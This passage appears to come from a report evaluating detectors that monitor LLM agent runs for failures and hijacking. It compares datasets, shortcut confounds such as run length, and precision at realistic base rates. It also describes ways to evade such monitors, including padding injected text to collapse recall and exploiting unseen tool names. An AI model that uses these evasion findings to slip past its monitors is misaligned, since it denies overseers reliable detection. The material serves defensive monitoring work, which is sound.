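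lift = detector's accuracy − accuracy of the best position rule

TrajAD tries to address part of this problem by requiring models to describe the error as well as name the step. In preliminary tests, models could name the right step about 71.5 per cent of the time, often without identifying the error. But a description passes if it has a text similarity of just over 20 per cent, and the altered steps come mostly from the middle of runs. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of a rule that always names the middle step, so nobody can calculate TrajAD's lift over that rule. The length of a run may also help with detection, since about a third of the anomalies contain unnecessary steps.

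Every synthetic anomaly in the Trajectory Guard test is one to three steps longer than the plan it came from. Step count alone could therefore separate good plans from bad ones fairly well, though not perfectly, because tasks differ in length. Advani does not report how Trajectory Guard compares with a step count. Trajectory Guard is also less precise on plans of more than ten steps. Advani attributes this to the limited capacity of the 128 numbers, but a detector that had learned to treat long plans as anomalous would also be less precise on them.

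The abnormal runs for TraceAegis also differ from normal ones in average length:

| Agent | Normal runs | Unfamiliar sequence | Familiar sequence, wrong content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 4.7 calls | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Purchasing | 9.0 calls | 7.3 | 10.2 |

A rule that flagged unusually short or long runs would catch some anomalies of both kinds. How many it would catch depends on the spread of the lengths, which the researchers don't give.

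In Deng's own system, run length had no significant relationship with success, and 97.4 per cent of runs longer than 15 steps succeeded. In 2,000 public runs by SWE-agent, which repairs software, failed runs were longer, averaging 30.1 steps against 16.0 for successful ones. Deng reports that four executing steps in a row occurred six times as often in these failed runs. Much of that difference is due to the length of the runs, and per step the pattern was only about three times as common.

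Run length matters most in the data that Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected for *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. They recorded runs by two groups of cooperating agents, one for stock-market questions and one for research and writing. They labelled a run anomalous if it contained an error, departed from the path an expert expected, or used any agent or tool more than once. The detectors received 16 features, including the number of steps, response times and the amount of text.

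XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was trained on labelled normal and anomalous runs. It was 98.0 per cent accurate on the stock-market runs and 94.8 per cent on the writing runs. SVDD, which draws a boundary around normal runs only, reached 96.5 and 89.6 per cent. Pathak and colleagues found that the numbers of tool calls and total steps were among the most influential features. Repeating a tool raises both numbers and also makes a run anomalous by definition, so the detectors could score well by picking up the rule used to label the runs.

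That rule would not suit the invoice agent, which often has good reason to search twice. In the stock-market test, XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalies, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. The missed runs tended to be short ones that had quietly gone off course, which are the runs where detectors would be most useful. The paper lists 4,275 runs in the stock-market collection, but its counts of normal and anomalous runs add up to 4,725, which also fits the size of the test set.

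### Which problem each dataset tests

| Data | Origin of the bad runs | Failure | Manipulation by outside text | Misuse of a credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | constructed by the researchers or testers | yes | yes | no |
| Deng | real use | yes | no | no |
| Trajectory Guard | synthetic, plus two outside collections | yes | partly | no |
| TrajAD | synthetic | yes | no | no |
| SILENT-Bench | the agent's own mistakes in a simulation | yes | no | no |
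| Pathak and colleagues | the agents' own runs, with varied prompts and models | yes | no | no |

None of these datasets covers misuse of a credential. If a thief calls the finance database directly with the agent's key, there is no run to examine, so the evidence has to come from other logs. If the thief gives orders through the agent instead, there is a run, and the closest examples are the improper requests in the TraceAegis data, such as searching for sensitive files.

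*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports tests of five detectors trained on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic runs. On AgentDojo, which contains recorded attacks on agents, their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. The same kinds of detector scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks.

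The detectors had learned clues specific to each collection. In AgentDrift, "2026" appeared in 74 per cent of the harmless training runs and 5 per cent of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, a search for five fixed attack phrases had an AUROC of 0.998. Attackers could also alter some clues. Adding 1,200 characters to the malicious text reduced one detector's recall from 77 to 3 per cent, though the researchers did not test whether the longer text still fooled the agent.

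New tools also make detection less accurate. A detector that reads the sequence of tools had an AUROC of 0.936 when all the tools were known and 0.674 when Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool's name. The share of harmless runs it wrongly flagged rose from 4.5 to 74 per cent. Hiding some names at random during training kept this share at 7 per cent or less. The wholesaler would face a milder version of this problem whenever it connected the invoice agent to a new system.

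One detector, AlignmentCheck, worked on both collections without training on either. It is a prompt released by Meta that has a language model compare each action with the user's request and decide whether the action serves a goal the user didn't set. On AgentDojo it had an AUROC of 0.93, whether the model was Llama 3.3 or Claude Sonnet 5.5. It needs no baseline of past runs, because the user's request defines what is normal. It may do better than the judges of silent failure because the record includes the extra action a hijacked agent takes, but not the actions an agent skips when it gives up.

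### Precision when one run in a hundred is bad

In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, bad runs made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test data. A company should expect a far smaller share, which lowers precision even if the detector works equally well.

The best detector in SILENT-Bench combines activations, tool errors and text embeddings. With a threshold that flags 10 per cent of successful runs, it finds 63.2 per cent of failures. If 1 per cent of runs are bad, then

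precision = (0.01 × 0.632) / (0.01 × 0.632 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.06

In 1,000 runs with ten failures, the detector would find about six of the failures and wrongly flag 99 successes. In the study's data, where 87 per cent of runs had failed, the same detector had a precision of 98 per cent. For the 1,000 runs, a stricter threshold that flags 5 per cent of successful runs would raise precision to 10 per cent but reduce recall to 57.6 per cent.

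The same calculation works for the other detectors. Where a paper doesn't report the share of good runs wrongly flagged, the table shows a figure calculated from the precision, the recall and the proportion of good runs in the test.

| Detector | Bad runs in the test | Bad runs found | Good runs flagged | Precision in the test | Precision if 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILENT-Bench, combined | 87% | 63% | 10% | 98% | 6% |
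| TraceAegis, triage | 50% | 96% | 3.3% | 97% | 23% |
| Trajectory Guard, synthetic plans | 46% | 91% | 5% | 94% | 16% |
| TrajAD | 50% | 82% | about 17% | 83% | about 5% |
| SVDD, stock market | 62% | 96% | 3.3% | 98% | 23% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 85% | 88% | 3.8% | 99% | 19% |

The detectors were tested on different tasks, so the last column can't be used to rank them. Its figures also depend on each detector performing as well on a company's own agents as it did in its test. Some are probably too high, because the trained detectors transferred badly from AgentDrift to AgentDojo.

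Low precision matters less for an agent with few runs. The invoice agent handles 34 invoices a day, so a detector that wrongly flagged a tenth of them would raise three or four false alarms a day, well within a budget of ten. Thirty such agents would raise about 100. Naagarajan and Streif advise using this kind of monitor to rank runs for human review. They also recommend keeping its alerts in the audit trail, because someone could use the same scores to find failed runs and quietly discard them.
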